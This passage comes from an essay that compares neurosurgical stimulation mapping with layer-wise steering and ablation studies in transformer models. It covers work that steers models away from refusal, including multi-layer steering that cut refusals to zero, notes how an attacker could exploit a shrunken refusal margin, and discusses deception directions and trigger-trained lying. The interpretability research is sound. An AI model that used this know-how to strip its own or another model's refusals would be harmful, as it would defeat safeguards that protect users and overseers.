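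A voltage at a distant electrode doesn't show that anything stopped working there. The pulses in *Local and distant responses to single pulse electrical stimulation* were too weak for patients to notice any effect, whereas language mapping uses long trains of pulses. The direction of the influence is also uncertain. Huang, Kay and colleagues (2026) point out in *Single pulse electrical stimulation in white matter modulates iEEG visual responses* that a pulse may excite a connected group of neurons, inhibit it or add noise to its activity.

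The errors patients make are stronger evidence that connections matter for behavior. *What Direct Electrostimulation of the Brain Taught Us About the Human Connectome* (Duffau, 2020) reports that during picture naming, stimulating the arcuate fasciculus, a language pathway, produces words with the wrong sounds, while stimulating the inferior fronto-occipital fasciculus, another language pathway, produces words with the wrong meaning. Where the two run close together, stimulation can disrupt both and leave the patient unable to name the picture. Duffau concludes that a responsive site is an entry point to a network and not a self-contained center for the function.

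### From stimulation sites to networks

If stimulation acts through a network, the sites where it produces a response might be enough to reconstruct that network. Coletta, Avesani and colleagues tried this in *Integrating direct electrical brain stimulation with the human connectome* (the connectome is a map of the connections between brain regions). They used 4,137 points from 612 glioma patients where stimulation had produced one of 12 kinds of response, including failure to find a word, speech arrest and movement. For each of the 2,906 points on the cortex, they used resting functional MRI from 1,000 healthy people to find the regions whose activity rose and fell with activity at that point. They then combined the results for all points with the same kind of response.

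The resulting networks covered on average 29.4 times as much of the brain as the stimulation points alone. Nobody stimulated most of this extra territory. The team inferred its involvement from correlated activity, but two regions can be correlated because both receive signals from a third. Fiber pathways reconstructed from scans of another 284 people provided anatomical support, linking the points stimulated below the cortex to the corresponding networks.

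Coletta and colleagues also report that the networks predict new stimulation points with 97.8% accuracy, but the test was fairly easy. They left out one point, rebuilt the network from the rest, and counted the prediction as correct if the left-out point fell in a region with more positive than negative correlations to the others. Neighboring patches of cortex tend to be active together, and sites with the same function often cluster, so many points could pass simply because they lie close to others. The test did not measure whether stimulating a new place would disrupt naming.

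Answering that question requires negative sites. The team's data had none, so they took 241 from a study of 37 other patients, which covered movement, sensation and speech arrest on the inner surface of the brain. They report high specificity on these sites, which is useful support for the networks but leaves most of the 12 kinds of response untested.

### The dispute over the gold standard

Neurosurgeons often call direct stimulation the gold standard for mapping brain function. Borchers, Himmelbach and colleagues (2012) challenged that description in *Direct electrical stimulation of human cortex*, arguing that the current's effects are poorly understood. The current acts on a mixture of cells and fibers, may excite some and inhibit others, and changes activity in connected regions. When stimulation changes behavior, the cause may lie in the local tissue, in a distant region or in the communication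 between them, so stimulation alone can't establish what the tissue under the electrode normally does.

*Re-establishing the merits of electrical brain stimulation* (Desmurget, Song and colleagues, 2013) defended the method as a source of evidence about brain function. Much of the case for the method rests on how orderly the results are. Duffau notes that repeating the stimulation at a site reproduces the response, and that a patient who suddenly can't name a picture can often still move an arm normally. If the current spread indiscriminately, we would expect messier results.

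The most practical argument comes from patient outcomes. When surgeons added tests of two-handed coordination during the operation, fewer patients had lasting problems with complex movements. Adding tests of the ability to infer what other people are thinking had a similar benefit. These results are good evidence that sparing positive sites protects patients, but they don't show that every spared site was necessary, because surgeons left those sites in place.

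The two sides are partly answering different questions. A surgeon needs to know whether cutting at a site will harm the patient, and cutting a fiber bundle can do so wherever the computation takes place. The objection that stimulation effects spread is therefore not very serious for surgery. It is much more serious for a scientist who wants to claim that naming happens at the stimulated site, and most depth maps encourage that kind of claim.

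### A signal that stays in the stream

The route from an intervention to its effects is easier to trace in a transformer than in a brain. A vector added to the residual stream at layer k remains there for every later layer unless something cancels it, so adding a vector can work at any layer from which the change reaches the layers that use it.

Take an invented model with 32 layers. When a request is harmful, the MLP at layer 5 adds a signal to the stream, a vector v̂ of length one. The MLP at layer 20 measures the stream's component along v̂ and triggers a refusal if it exceeds ½. No other layer writes or reads along this direction. If s is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, the component that reaches layer 20 is

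a₂₀ = h₂₀ · v̂ = s.

One researcher adds v̂ to the stream just before layer l while the model processes harmless requests. The vector reaches layer 20 if it enters in time:

a₂₀ = 1 for l ≤ 20, and 0 for l > 20.

Another researcher uses harmful requests and removes the component along v̂ just before layer l. Before layer 5 has run, there is nothing to remove, and layer 5 then writes the signal as usual. After layer 20 has read the signal, removing it makes no difference. So

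a₂₀ = 0 for 6 ≤ l ≤ 20, and 1 for every other l.

A third researcher zeroes the output of one MLP at a time, again on harmful requests. Zeroing the MLP at layer 5 prevents the signal from being written. Zeroing the one at layer 20 leaves the signal in place but prevents the refusal.

| Intervention | Layers 1–4 | Layer 5 | Layers 6–19 | Layer 20 | Layers 21–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the signal | Refusal appears | Refusal appears | Refusal appears | Refusal appears | No change |
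| Ablate its direction | No change | No change | Refusal disappears | Refusal disappears | No change |
| Remove the layer's MLP | No change | Refusal disappears | No change | Refusal disappears | No change |

All three maps are correct. The map for adding the signal is flat from layer 1 to layer 20 and drops only after the reader at layer 20. The ablation map covers layers 6 to 20, leaving out layer 5, which writes the signal. Summarizing the ablation map by its midpoint would place refusal at layer 13, which does nothing in this model. Removing each MLP in turn identifies layer 5, but it also identifies layer 20. The researcher could tell the writer from the reader by measuring a₂₀ after each removal, since it falls to zero only when layer 5 is removed.

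Real models probably spread the writing and reading over many layers. Let gⱼ be the amount of signal that layer j writes, and kⱼ the effect on refusal for each unit of signal that layer j reads. If each reader responds in proportion to the signal, adding one unit before layer l changes refusal by

A(l) = kₗ + kₗ₊₁ + … + k₃₂.

The drop from one layer to the next, A(l) − A(l + 1), is kₗ, the contribution of the reader at layer l. Readers therefore appear in the slope of this map, not in its height. Ablating the direction before layer l has an effect of

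B(l) = (g₁ + … + gₗ₋₁)(kₗ + … + k₃₂),

the signal written so far multiplied by the reading still to come.

If all 32 layers write and read equally, B(l) is proportional to (l − 1)(33 − l), which is largest at layer 17. Ablating the direction there removes 52% of the signal's total effect, compared with 6% at layer 2 or layer 32. An ablation map can therefore peak clearly in the middle of a network even when every layer does exactly the same job. This makes a middle peak weak evidence for a special middle layer, though it doesn't prove that the peaks in real models are artifacts.

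The invented model also predicts that A(l) will be highest at layer 1 if all the readers push toward refusal. This prediction often fails, and Raj found the best steering layers well into the network. Later layers may correct an early push, as the experiments on error-correcting basins suggest. A steering vector computed at an early layer may also contain little of the signal, because the network has not yet produced it.

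### Adding a vector and taking it away again

A researcher can find out how long a model depends on an added vector by subtracting it at a later layer. In the invented model, a vector added at layer 7 has no effect if the researcher subtracts it before layer 20, but has its full effect if the researcher subtracts it after that layer.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, ran this test on Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) and Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers). They gave the models simple word tasks, such as translating from English to Spanish after ten examples, and broke each task by shuffling the example answers. They then restored it with a steering vector built from the outputs of a few attention heads on correct prompts.

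The team tested seven effective vectors in each model. In all 14 cases, subtracting the vector eliminated the task-specific effect unless they did so late in the network. The earliest layer at which much of the effect survived subtraction ranged from 22 to 24 in Qwen and from 18 to 25 in Llama. The main experiments added the vectors at layers 7 and 8. A depth map would attribute the effect to those early layers, even though it depended on the vector remaining present for at least ten more layers.

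Subtracting the vector could eliminate the effect even if an intermediate layer had already used and cancelled it, because the subtraction would then push the model in the opposite direction. The result is therefore good evidence that the early push did not quickly become a stable, independent state, but weaker evidence of exactly where the model uses the vector.

Two ways of mapping depth can give very different results for the same layer. Shih and colleagues replaced the activation at the last token of a shuffled prompt with the activation from the correct prompt. When they did this at the chosen layer and every later one, the model preferred the right answer on all 64 test prompts, and they scored that improvement as 1. Replacing the activation at the chosen layer alone scored 0.014 in Qwen and −0.015 in Llama, while steering at the same layer scored 0.544 and 0.824.

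So a map made by steering would show the layer as a strong site, while a map made by patching would show no effect there. The doses were very different. The steering vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change between prompts in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At natural size, their scores fell to 0.007 in Qwen and 0.017 in Llama. The task information may also have been at other token positions at that depth, or the model may have assembled it only later. Adding the vector after the last layer had almost no effect in either model, so it was not simply pushing the right word into the output.

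### What carries refusal steering

Steering away from refusal has to work through particular attention blocks and MLPs after the steered layer. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) looked for these components in three models, steering at layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 20 of Qwen 3 8B. They used the steering vector both to suppress refusals of harmful requests and to induce refusals of harmless ones.

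Researchers treated the network from the steered layer onward as a graph, with an edge wherever the output of one component enters another. They estimated how much each edge contributed to the steered answer and kept those that contributed most. To test the selection, they steered the model while holding the remaining edges at their unsteered values. Between 8% and 11% of the edges were enough to recover 85% of the effect on the model's choice of words. In Gemma, randomly chosen circuits with twice as many edges recovered less than 10% of the effect.

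The route also depended surprisingly little on how the team made the vector. In Gemma and Llama, they compared a difference-in-means vector with two trained vectors. The vectors' directions differed considerably, with cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 (1 would mean the same direction). Yet their circuits overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and each vector worked well through the circuits found for the others. Which components respond to a vector seems to depend more on the network than on the exact vector.

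The team then blocked parts of the route. An attention head separately computes scores, which determine which earlier tokens it draws on, and values, which are the information it copies from those tokens. The losses below are averages over three models and both steering directions.

| What the team blocked | Loss of steering effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All changes in attention scores | 8.8 |
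| All changes in attention values | 64.0 |
| The vector's direct contribution to attention values | 47.0 |
| The vector's direct contribution to MLP inputs | 45.2 |

Steering mostly keeps attention on the same tokens but changes the information drawn from them. Attention and the MLPs make nearly equal direct contributions. The 64-point figure for attention is higher because it includes changes passed on by earlier components. The balance varied between models. When the team steered Llama away from refusal, blocking the direct route into the MLPs caused a 76-point drop, compared with 38 points for the direct route into attention values.

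When Gemma is steered at layer 15, some of the attention heads that pick up the vector are in that layer, but others are in layers 16, 22 and 23, and one is in the last layer. In one head, the vector's contribution translates into words like "prohibition" and "forbidding". Another head, in layer 17, counteracts the steering. A depth map of steering at layer 15 would show none of these details. Cheng and colleagues tested only one steering layer per model, so it is unknown whether the effect of steering at a different depth would follow the same path.

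### One stored value, two routes

Shih and colleagues also built a task in which they knew exactly how an internal value should change. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write its position after each one. The position included a hidden bit, a 0 or 1 that depended on the order of the moves. Two versions of the task, called Q₈ and D₈ after the mathematical groups that define them, differed only in the rule for updating this bit.

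At layer 12, the team changed the model's internal representation of the current bit without changing the written text. If the model used that value, it should apply the next move to the altered bit. It did so in 80% of the Q₈ trials and 91% of the D₈ trials, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the team changed the next move, the answer changed accordingly, so the edit had not simply planted a fixed answer. Editing one direction in the 3,584-dimensional stream was enough to produce the effect in Q₈, and editing two was enough in D₈.

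To find the route from the stored bit to the next one, the team disabled 38 candidate components one at a time. They measured the effect as the share of trials that followed the altered bit minus the share that followed the original. In Q₈, one attention edge at layer 22 carries information from the current bit's token to the position where the model predicts the next bit. Blocking this edge removed 94% of the effect, while disabling the next most important component removed about 15%. Restoring the edge brought the effect back, and blocking a matching edge from the visible part of the position made almost no difference.

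In D₈, the same edge was the most important, but blocking it removed only 24%. The team had to block four edges, at layers 19, 22, 23 and 25, to remove 68.7% on average. Blocking these four did more damage than blocking 99.6% of 1,000 random sets of the same size.

The edge at layer 23 shows how a one-at-a-time search can mislead. Blocking it alone lowered the score by only 0.069, from about 0.78. But with the other three edges already blocked, blocking it lowered the score by a further 0.258, a third of the original effect. A researcher who ranked the four edges by their individual effects would have put this one last.

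The two versions shared a base model, training method and editing layer, and the edit worked well in both. A map of where the edit succeeds could therefore look much the same for the two tasks, even though one depends on a single connection and the other on several. Refusal steering looks closer to D₈, since even Gemma needed about 900 edges to recover most of the effect. An attacker or defender who found a good layer for steering refusal would still not know how many later connections they had to block to stop the steering from working.

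## Why a silent site may still be involved

When stimulation at a site causes no errors, the surgeon usually treats that site as safe to remove. This rule has served patients well. But the removed tissue may have contributed to speech before the operation, even if the patient speaks normally without it. Similarly, a network's layers may contribute to its safety behavior even if intervening on them has no measured effect.

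### The record of negative mapping

Surgeons used to think they had to find at least one positive language site before cutting, to prove that the stimulation was working. To find one, they often had to open the skull well beyond the tumor. *Functional Outcome after Language Mapping for Glioma Resection* (Sanai, Mirzadeh and Berger, 2008) reports on a different policy in 250 patients in San Francisco. The surgeons exposed the tumor and up to 3 cm around it, stimulated each site three times at up to 6 mA, and left 1 cm of tissue around any positive site. They went ahead with the resection even if they found no positive site.

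Of 3,281 sites, 94.3% were negative. A week after surgery, 56 of the 250 patients had new or worse language problems, but at six months only 4 of the 243 survivors did. The results for patients with no positive site in a mapped lobe are the most direct test of the policy:

| Lobe | Patients mapped | No positive site there | Early language deficit | Permanent deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 151 | 59 | 12 | 1 |
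| Temporal | 186 | 129 | 12 | 2 |
| Parietal | 61 | 48 | 2 | 0 |

*Awake Craniotomy for Brain Tumors Near Eloquent Cortex* describes another series, of 309 patients. Neurological deficits worsened in 9% of patients with negative maps and 21% of those in whom the surgeons found functional tissue. A tumor next to a positive site is harder to remove safely anyway, so this difference doesn't measure how reliable negative sites are.

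These are good results, but they don't test every negative site. Surgeons cut only where the tumor was, so most of the 3,094 negative sites in San Francisco were probably not removed. The results also depend on how closely researchers look for deficits. Sanai and colleagues noted mild problems, such as using a wrong word, but did not class them as aphasia. *Beyond the cortex, early deficits, late recovery*, a systematic review of ten studies, found rates of lasting language deficits from 0 to 47%. Much of that variation came from when and how each team tested.

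Recovery can also hide a loss. Mandonnet (2021), in *Should Complex Cognitive Functions Be Mapped With Direct Electrostimulation in Wide-Awake Surgery?*, points out that patients who regain nearly normal scores are often slower and tire more easily, and that both problems are linked to whether they work afterwards. Penfield called tissue "dispensable" if removing it causes at most a small or temporary loss (Aron, Jonas and colleagues, 2021, *Language Mapping Using Stereo Electroencephalography*), but such tissue can still take part in language.

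### How little three trials rule out

The outcome studies look even better when one considers how weak the evidence is at each site. If stimulation disrupts a task on a proportion p of trials, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still give a clean run at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible (one-sided 95% bound) |
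|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

The usual surgical rule is even looser, because it also counts a site as negative when one trial in three produces a failure. That result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 86%.

Surgery goes well anyway partly because few sites are essential to begin with. Suppose that 6% of sites are essential for naming, that stimulation disrupts 80% of trials there, and that patients fail 10% of trials everywhere else. An essential site then passes as negative 10.4% of the time, and any other site 97.2% of the time. The share of negative sites that are essential is

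(0.06 × 0.104) / (0.06 × 0.104 + 0.94 × 0.972) ≈ 0.7%.

Nobody knows what share of a model's layers contribute to refusal. If half of them did, the same test would leave a 10% chance that a silent layer contributes. A surgeon's confidence in negative sites therefore doesn't carry over to a depth map, even one made with equal care.

Thirty prompts are better than three trials, but still too few to establish an absence. In Zong and colleagues' Llama pair, most four-layer blocks transferred no refusals in 30 requests, but each could still have a true rate of nearly 10%. The blocks also had much larger effects together than separately. These bounds account only for sampling error. Running thousands of trials would narrow them, but would not correct for an intervention that was too weak or prompts of the wrong kind.

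### What correct answers reveal

Nearly 70% of the San Francisco patients whose temporal lobe was mapped had no positive site there, although most accounts of language give that lobe a central role. Belkhir, Garcea and colleagues (2026), in *Causal parametric language mapping with electrical stimulation during awake neurosurgery*, suspected that surgeons were discarding information, because a trial counts as unaffected if the patient names the picture correctly during stimulation without an obvious hesitation. The team therefore measured exactly how long each correct answer took.

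One study analyzed 2,236 picture-naming trials from 19 patients at two American hospitals. The surgeon stimulated the cortex in 867 of them, at 0.5 mA below the current that caused afterdischarges. Patients made errors on 14.1% of the stimulated trials and 7.7% of the others. Allowing for errors the patients would probably have made anyway, stimulation caused an error about 7% of the time. A surgeon using conventional mapping would learn nothing more from the remaining stimulated trials.

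Stimulation slowed the correct answers too, and stronger currents caused longer delays. Answers were slower when the site was within 8.5 mm of one where stimulation had caused an error, in the same patient or another. They were also slower when nerve fibers, as estimated from brain scans, strongly connected the site to an error site. Within a patient, once the team accounted for connections, distance predicted nothing further. But connections explained only about 4% of the variation in response times, so one slow answer is very weak evidence about its site.

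When stimulation began also mattered. To name a picture, a person has to find the word and then assemble and produce its sounds. In the posterior temporal and inferior parietal regions, which help find the word, stimulation slowed answers most when it began early. In the regions that control speech movements, it slowed them most when it began later. The usual practice of starting the current as the picture appears worked best on average, but not in every region. The current stayed on for nearly three seconds, so even an early start covered the later stages of naming, but Belkhir and colleagues suggest that its effect fades before a late-acting region becomes active.

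They checked this against recordings from 11 epilepsy patients who named pictures without stimulation. Regions most vulnerable to late stimulation also tended to become active late (R² = 0.28). I find this the most convincing part of the study because the recordings came from different patients and involved no stimulation.

Belkhir and colleagues also wanted to know whether other regions could share a site's work. Their measure was a slope,

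s = change in response time / change in duration of stimulation.

If stimulation blocks a step that no other region can do, another 100 ms of current should delay the answer by another 100 ms, a slope of 1. If several regions share the step, the added delay should be shorter. The slope was close to 1 in the anterior supramarginal gyrus and the speech sensorimotor cortex, which help plan and produce sounds. In the left posterior middle temporal gyrus, which helps find words, an extra 100 ms of current added only 21 ms. The average across all sites was 38 ms. The team calls the regions with a slope near 1 bottlenecks and attributes the smaller delays to several regions sharing the work.

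The slope is less reliable than the other results, because surgeons often stop the current when the patient answers. If they always started it at the same point in the trial and stopped it half a second after the answer, the slope would be exactly 1 even if the current did nothing. The main analysis also left out correct answers that began after the current had stopped, so a short stimulation could only be paired with a quick answer. This excluded 52 of 745 correct trials, but it pushes the slope in the same direction.

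Belkhir and colleagues reply that the slope varies between regions and is steeper where stimulation causes more errors. But surgeons could have different habits in different regions, so this doesn't fully answer the objection. Better evidence comes from one spot in the speech area, where 35% of correct answers began only after the current stopped, so the surgeon can't have been waiting for the answer in those trials. Setting the duration at random before each trial would settle the question. Until someone does that, we should also be careful with the team's finding that onset and duration together predicted 43.8% of the variation in response times, since duration alone accounted for 38.4%.

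Some silent sites may not be involved at all. Belkhir and colleagues expect many negative trials to carry no information about function, and they think surgeons should still use errors to decide what to spare. Nobody has yet tested whether using response times would improve patients' outcomes.

### Strength, timing, task and readout

Response times reveal some effects that error counts miss, but only if the stimulation could have an effect. The simplest reason for a false negative is too little current. Aron and colleagues cite work with electrodes inside the brain that needed at least 1.5 mA to avoid false negatives. Like Roux and colleagues, they recommend setting the current as high as possible without causing afterdischarges.

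An experiment on refusal shows the same problem in a transformer. In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) used a difference-in-means vector at layer 20 to steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct away from refusal. The model refused 89 of 100 harmful requests without steering, 92 with a coefficient of −3, and 69 with a coefficient of −5. A depth map made at −3 would have shown layer 20 as silent.

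The timing of stimulation corresponds roughly to the choice of token position. The first token of a model's answer often settles whether it refuses, so Saadatinia and colleagues looked for refusal features there. They expected activations at the end of the request to reflect mostly its topic. To keep the topic constant, they compared each harmful request with the same request under instructions that made the model comply. An intervention at the right layer can fail because it changes a token that the model doesn't use for the decision.

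The task also has to use the function that the site supports. According to Aron and colleagues, simple speech tasks such as counting or reciting the alphabet miss about two-thirds of the language sites that more targeted tasks detect. Naming and reading detect the most sites in most regions, but the best task varies by region, and hospitals haven't agreed on a standard set of tasks.

Stimulation produces even fewer noticeable effects in some regions when patients have no task. Fox, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation*, stimulated 1,537 sites in 67 epilepsy patients at rest and asked them whether they noticed anything. The patients noticed nothing at 63% of the sites. The silent share was 45% in the network for movement and touch but 79% in the default network, a group of regions associated with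 more abstract thought. Weak current is unlikely to be the main explanation, because responsive sites needed 4.7 mA on average, while silent ones stayed silent up to an average of 6.5 mA. The silent sites in the default network may still have a function, since the patients had no task that might need them.

A researcher can wrongly conclude that a layer is uninvolved by testing it with prompts that rarely produce the behavior. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) used social pressure to try to make a Qwen model abandon correct answers, and it did so on only 1 of 27 facts. If someone used those 27 questions to find the layers that cause this behavior, removing even an essential layer could prevent at most one wrong answer, so the results would look nearly the same at every depth.

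The readout can be too coarse even when the task is right. For a model, the nearest equivalent to a slow correct answer is a refusal that survives by a smaller margin. Let m be the log-odds of refusing, the logarithm of the probability of refusal divided by the probability of compliance. The probability of refusal is then

P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ).

If ablating a layer lowers m from 6 to 2, the probability of refusal falls from 99.8% to 88%. A model that always picks the more likely option still refuses, so a count of refusals shows no effect. Yet the layer supplied two-thirds of the margin, and an attacker with a slightly more persuasive request might now succeed. Log-odds are easy to record, so there is little reason to report refusal counts alone.

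### When another site can take over

Even a strong, well-timed intervention with a sensitive readout can show no effect if another site performs the same function. Mandonnet discusses this possibility for complex abilities that depend on several networks working together. A weak current at one point may not disrupt their joint activity, or may disrupt it on one trial and not the next because the brain is in a different state.

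One way to test whether silent sites are involved is to stimulate several at once. Gonen, Gazit and colleagues (2017), in *Intra-operative multi-site stimulation*, tried this with 15 tumor patients in Tel Aviv. After ordinary mapping, they placed a strip of electrodes on cortex where stimulation had caused no language problem. They stimulated two places on the strip separately, to confirm that both were silent, and then together. In some tests they added a third place with a handheld probe. They counted an effect only if it occurred three times without signs of seizure activity.

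Stimulating silent sites together disturbed language in 11 of the 15 patients, including two in whom single-site stimulation had never had an effect. The problems included wrong sounds, failure to find a word, and, in one patient, grammatical errors. The current at each site was no higher than in the earlier mapping, so the result wasn't due to a stronger current at one site.

Language may fail only when both sites are stimulated because both feed a third region that needs only one of them. Or each site might belong to a different network, with language failing only when both networks are disrupted. Gonen and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the two currents combined to affect the tissue in between, in which case the effect would come from electrical spread rather than from one site backing up the other. The surgeons spared the sites they found this way, and no patient had a new deficit,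 but there was no comparison group to show whether sparing them helped.

When either of two sites is enough to sustain a behavior, only disabling both will reveal their role. A 32-layer transformer has 496 pairs of layers and 4,960 sets of three. Testing every pair is feasible for a small model, but testing every larger combination soon becomes impractical.

Saadatinia and colleagues also steered several layers at once. They chose sparse-autoencoder features that were active together in successive layers and pointed in similar directions, and combined them into one steering vector per layer. Steering Llama this way with a coefficient of −3 reduced refusals from 89% to zero, whereas steering layer 20 alone with the same coefficient had no effect.

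Other layers may have compensated for the push at layer 20. Saadatinia and colleagues offer this as a reason for steering at several layers, and it would fit the error-correcting basins found by Finlayson and colleagues, but Saadatinia's team did not measure compensation. The two methods also differed in more than the number of layers. The team built the vectors from different tokens and comparisons, and equal coefficients needn't mean equally strong pushes. As refusals disappeared, median perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, rose from 13.4 to 35.7. Some increase is normal when a model stops giving stock refusals, but the team counted refusals by keyword, so a garbled answer would also have counted as a success.

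Their other experiments make the number of layers look less important. In Llama, restricting their method to a single layer reduced sycophancy more than the full version did (0.193 against 0.128 on their scale) and disturbed the text less. But in Gemma, only the full version reduced sycophancy while keeping the text fluent. Steering with ordinary difference-in-means vectors at the same layers brought no comparable benefit. Multi-layer steering can reveal effects that single-layer steering misses, but we can't tell from this comparison how often backup is the reason.

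Ablation experiments give more direct evidence of backup. In an early study of GPT-2 Small, Kevin Wang and colleagues disabled the attention heads that supplied a missing name at the end of a sentence, and other heads made up for much of the loss. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result, which they called the Hydra effect. When they removed a whole attention layer during factual recall, a later one often contributed more.

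The effect of an ablation therefore has two parts. If the component adds d to the score of the right answer, and the later components add r more once it is gone, the score falls by

Δ = d − r.

Ablating a component with d = 2 and r = 1.8 lowers the score by only 0.2, so a map of Δ would show the component as almost silent. To separate d from r, a researcher can repeat the ablation while holding all later components at their original values. The score then drops by d, and subtracting the first drop from this one gives the repair, r.

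In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text across several families of models. The repair was usually incomplete, varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes overshot. They traced part of it to the final normalization step, and this part needs no backup component. Suppose the residual stream has length 10, and a head adds a part of length 3 at right angles to the rest. Without the head, the length is √91, about 9.54, so normalization scales up the rest by 4.8%. If the head supplied 1 point of a total score of 6, the other 5 points become 5.24. The score falls by 0.76 instead of 1, although no other component has changed its output.

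None of these ablation studies concerned refusal or deception. Backup also doesn't always require later components to adapt. For example, the easily overlooked edge at layer 23 in Shih and colleagues' D₈ task may have carried some of the same information as the other three edges.

### A deception direction that could be read but not steered

These problems bear on a recent negative result about deception. Nyoma reports that lies leave a clear trace in several small models. A classifier trained on one family of models detected lies in another with an average AUC of 0.933 (the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer). But steering Qwen2.5-1.5B with a deception direction did not make it start to lie. Nyoma concludes that deception in these models is "linearly readable but not linearly writable".

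Nyoma made a difference-in-means vector from lies and honest answers, and added it while the model answered factual questions it normally got right. The right word disappeared from all eight answers, but most of the changed answers were nonsense or fiction, such as "Snowfall" in place of Everest. When Nyoma counted only specific, plausible false answers, the score was 0 of 8 at every layer and strength. Moderate strengths mostly produced answers that expressed uncertainty. Subtracting the vector from a lying model did not restore the truth in any of the eight cases.

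Changing the criterion was right, and the paper clearly shows how a loose readout can create a result. But the strict criterion may miss some lies, because it accepted only particular forms. With only eight facts, the true success rate could also be as high as 31%. Repeating the test at other layers doesn't lower that limit much, because the facts were the same.

The reading and steering results are also harder to compare than they seem. The classifier with the AUC of 0.933 didn't use the steering vector. It compared each activation with those from 48 neutral prompts and learned how to weight the similarities. The lies came from prompts that set up a fictional game, so a good deal of the steering vector probably represented fiction. The odd answers suggest that steering did change the model's output, but without making it deceptive.

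Before a null result like this can count against a site or a direction, several other explanations have to go:

| What could hide an effect | How to check | Nyoma's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The push is too weak | Raise it until the output degrades | Done |
| The layer or token is wrong | Try several of each | Several layers, during generation |
| The prompts give no occasion for the behavior | Include prompts where it sometimes occurs | Plain factual questions in one direction, requested lies in the other |
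| The readout is too coarse or too narrow | Record log-probabilities and accept any false answer | Specific false answers only |
| Other layers compensate | Intervene at several layers together | Results given layer by layer |
| The vector represents something else | Build it from a different kind of prompt | A vector from a bluffing game also failed |
| The procedure doesn't work in this model | Steer a behavior that is known to respond | No such control reported |
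| There are too few trials | Give the upper bound | Eight facts, so up to 31% |

The missing control for the procedure seems to me the most serious gap. It corresponds to the positive site that surgeons once had to find before they trusted a negative one. Sanai and colleagues could drop that requirement because they tracked outcomes in 250 patients. Someone steering a model has no such record, but can run the control in a few minutes.

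Some evidence also suggests that deception can respond to steering under other conditions. In the same paper, Nyoma trained GPT-2 Small to lie when it saw a trigger, and steering it toward honesty raised the number of correct answers from 7.7 to 10 out of 20, averaged over three runs. Steering also changed how often larger models lied in experiments by Wang, Zhang and Sun and by Huan and colleagues. Those experiments differ from Nyoma's in model, prompts and vectors as well as number of layers. The obvious next test is to steer Qwen2.5-1.5B at several layers at once, on a few hundred facts, and record the probability of every false answer.

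## Why a responsive site may not hold the behavior

A surgeon or researcher can also make the opposite mistake and credit a site with a function that doesn't depend on it. In surgery, a positive site is a false positive if the patient could lose it without lasting harm. This can happen when current travels through connecting fibers to an essential region elsewhere. It can also happen because other regions can take over the function in the months after an operation, but not during the few seconds of stimulation.

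Mahon, Miozzo and Pilcher (2019), in *Direct electrical stimulation mapping of cognitive functions in the human brain*, treat stimulation as a temporary lesion that can show whether a region is necessary for a task. They also describe a series of patients in whom stimulating the inferior longitudinal fasciculus, a pathway along the temporal lobe, caused naming errors only if the front of that lobe was free of long-standing disease. In the other patients, naming had apparently shifted to another route. If the brain can reroute naming around a slow-growing tumor, it may also do so after surgery.

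### Patients who lost a positive site

Surgeons usually spare positive sites, so they rarely learn what removing them would have done. Most exceptions come from epilepsy surgery, where sparing the tissue can let the seizures continue.

*Speech arrest with stimulation may not reliably predict language deficit* (Seeck, Pegna and colleagues, 2006) gives a detailed account of a 20-year-old woman with severe epilepsy. Currents of 5 to 7 mA at the back of her left temporal lobe stopped her speech and, at some sites, her comprehension. A first, partial operation left her language unchanged but did not cure the seizures. Eight months later, the surgeons removed the whole area. The seizures stopped, and she could still speak fluently and understand speech. But her score on a naming test, out of 34, was 14 before surgery, 15 after the first operation and 7 after the second.

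Stimulation gave a false positive for comprehension but not for naming. When doctors briefly put each half of the patient's brain to sleep, comprehension seemed to rely more on the right side, so current applied on the left may have disrupted it from a distance. Her brain malformation may also have caused language to reorganize early in life. Seeck and colleagues still advise sparing sites where stimulation disrupts language in patients whose brain damage occurred later in life.

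The team that first described the basal temporal language area, on the underside of the temporal lobe, found no significant language deficit after removing it, but later studies did, as *Cognitive and Emotional Mapping With SEEG* recounts. Krauss, Fisher and colleagues (1996), in *Cognitive effects of resecting basal temporal language areas*, mapped 25 patients before surgery. According to *Picture naming*, naming declined in those who lost positive sites and improved in those who kept them. In a later series, 57% of patients who lost such a site had an early decline in naming, compared with 9% of the others. The difference was no longer statistically significant at two years, but with only 20 patients, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

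Differences in current strength may explain part of the disagreement. *Beyond Broca's and Wernicke's* reports that strong stimulation in this area disrupted both speaking and understanding, while weaker stimulation disrupted only naming. Patients tend to lose naming ability after the operation, so the weaker stimulation better predicted the outcome.

Rolinski, Austermuehle and colleagues, in *Functional MRI and direct cortical stimulation*, followed 17 epilepsy patients for a year, and four of them lost some language ability. Surgery had removed tissue at or near a positive site in two of those four and in two of the 13 who did not decline, so removal predicted a loss with 50% sensitivity and 85% specificity. Two of the four patients who had such tissue removed therefore declined, compared with two of the 13 who did not have it removed. These numbers are too small to give a reliable rate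 of false positives.

Reports of completely harmless removals seem to be rare. Aron and colleagues found very few reports of false positives, and describe one in which the language errors were inconsistent and did not recur when the surgeon stimulated the site again during the operation. Relias Media's *Ictal Speech Arrest in Seizures from the Superior Frontal Gyrus* describes two patients whose speech stopped under stimulation near a tumor. After surgery, one had no deficit and the other wrote slightly more slowly, but the surgeons may have left some of the responsive cortex in place. Surgeons also tend to remove positive sites only when they expect the patient to cope, so these cases probably make removal look safer than it is.

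### The best edit at every location

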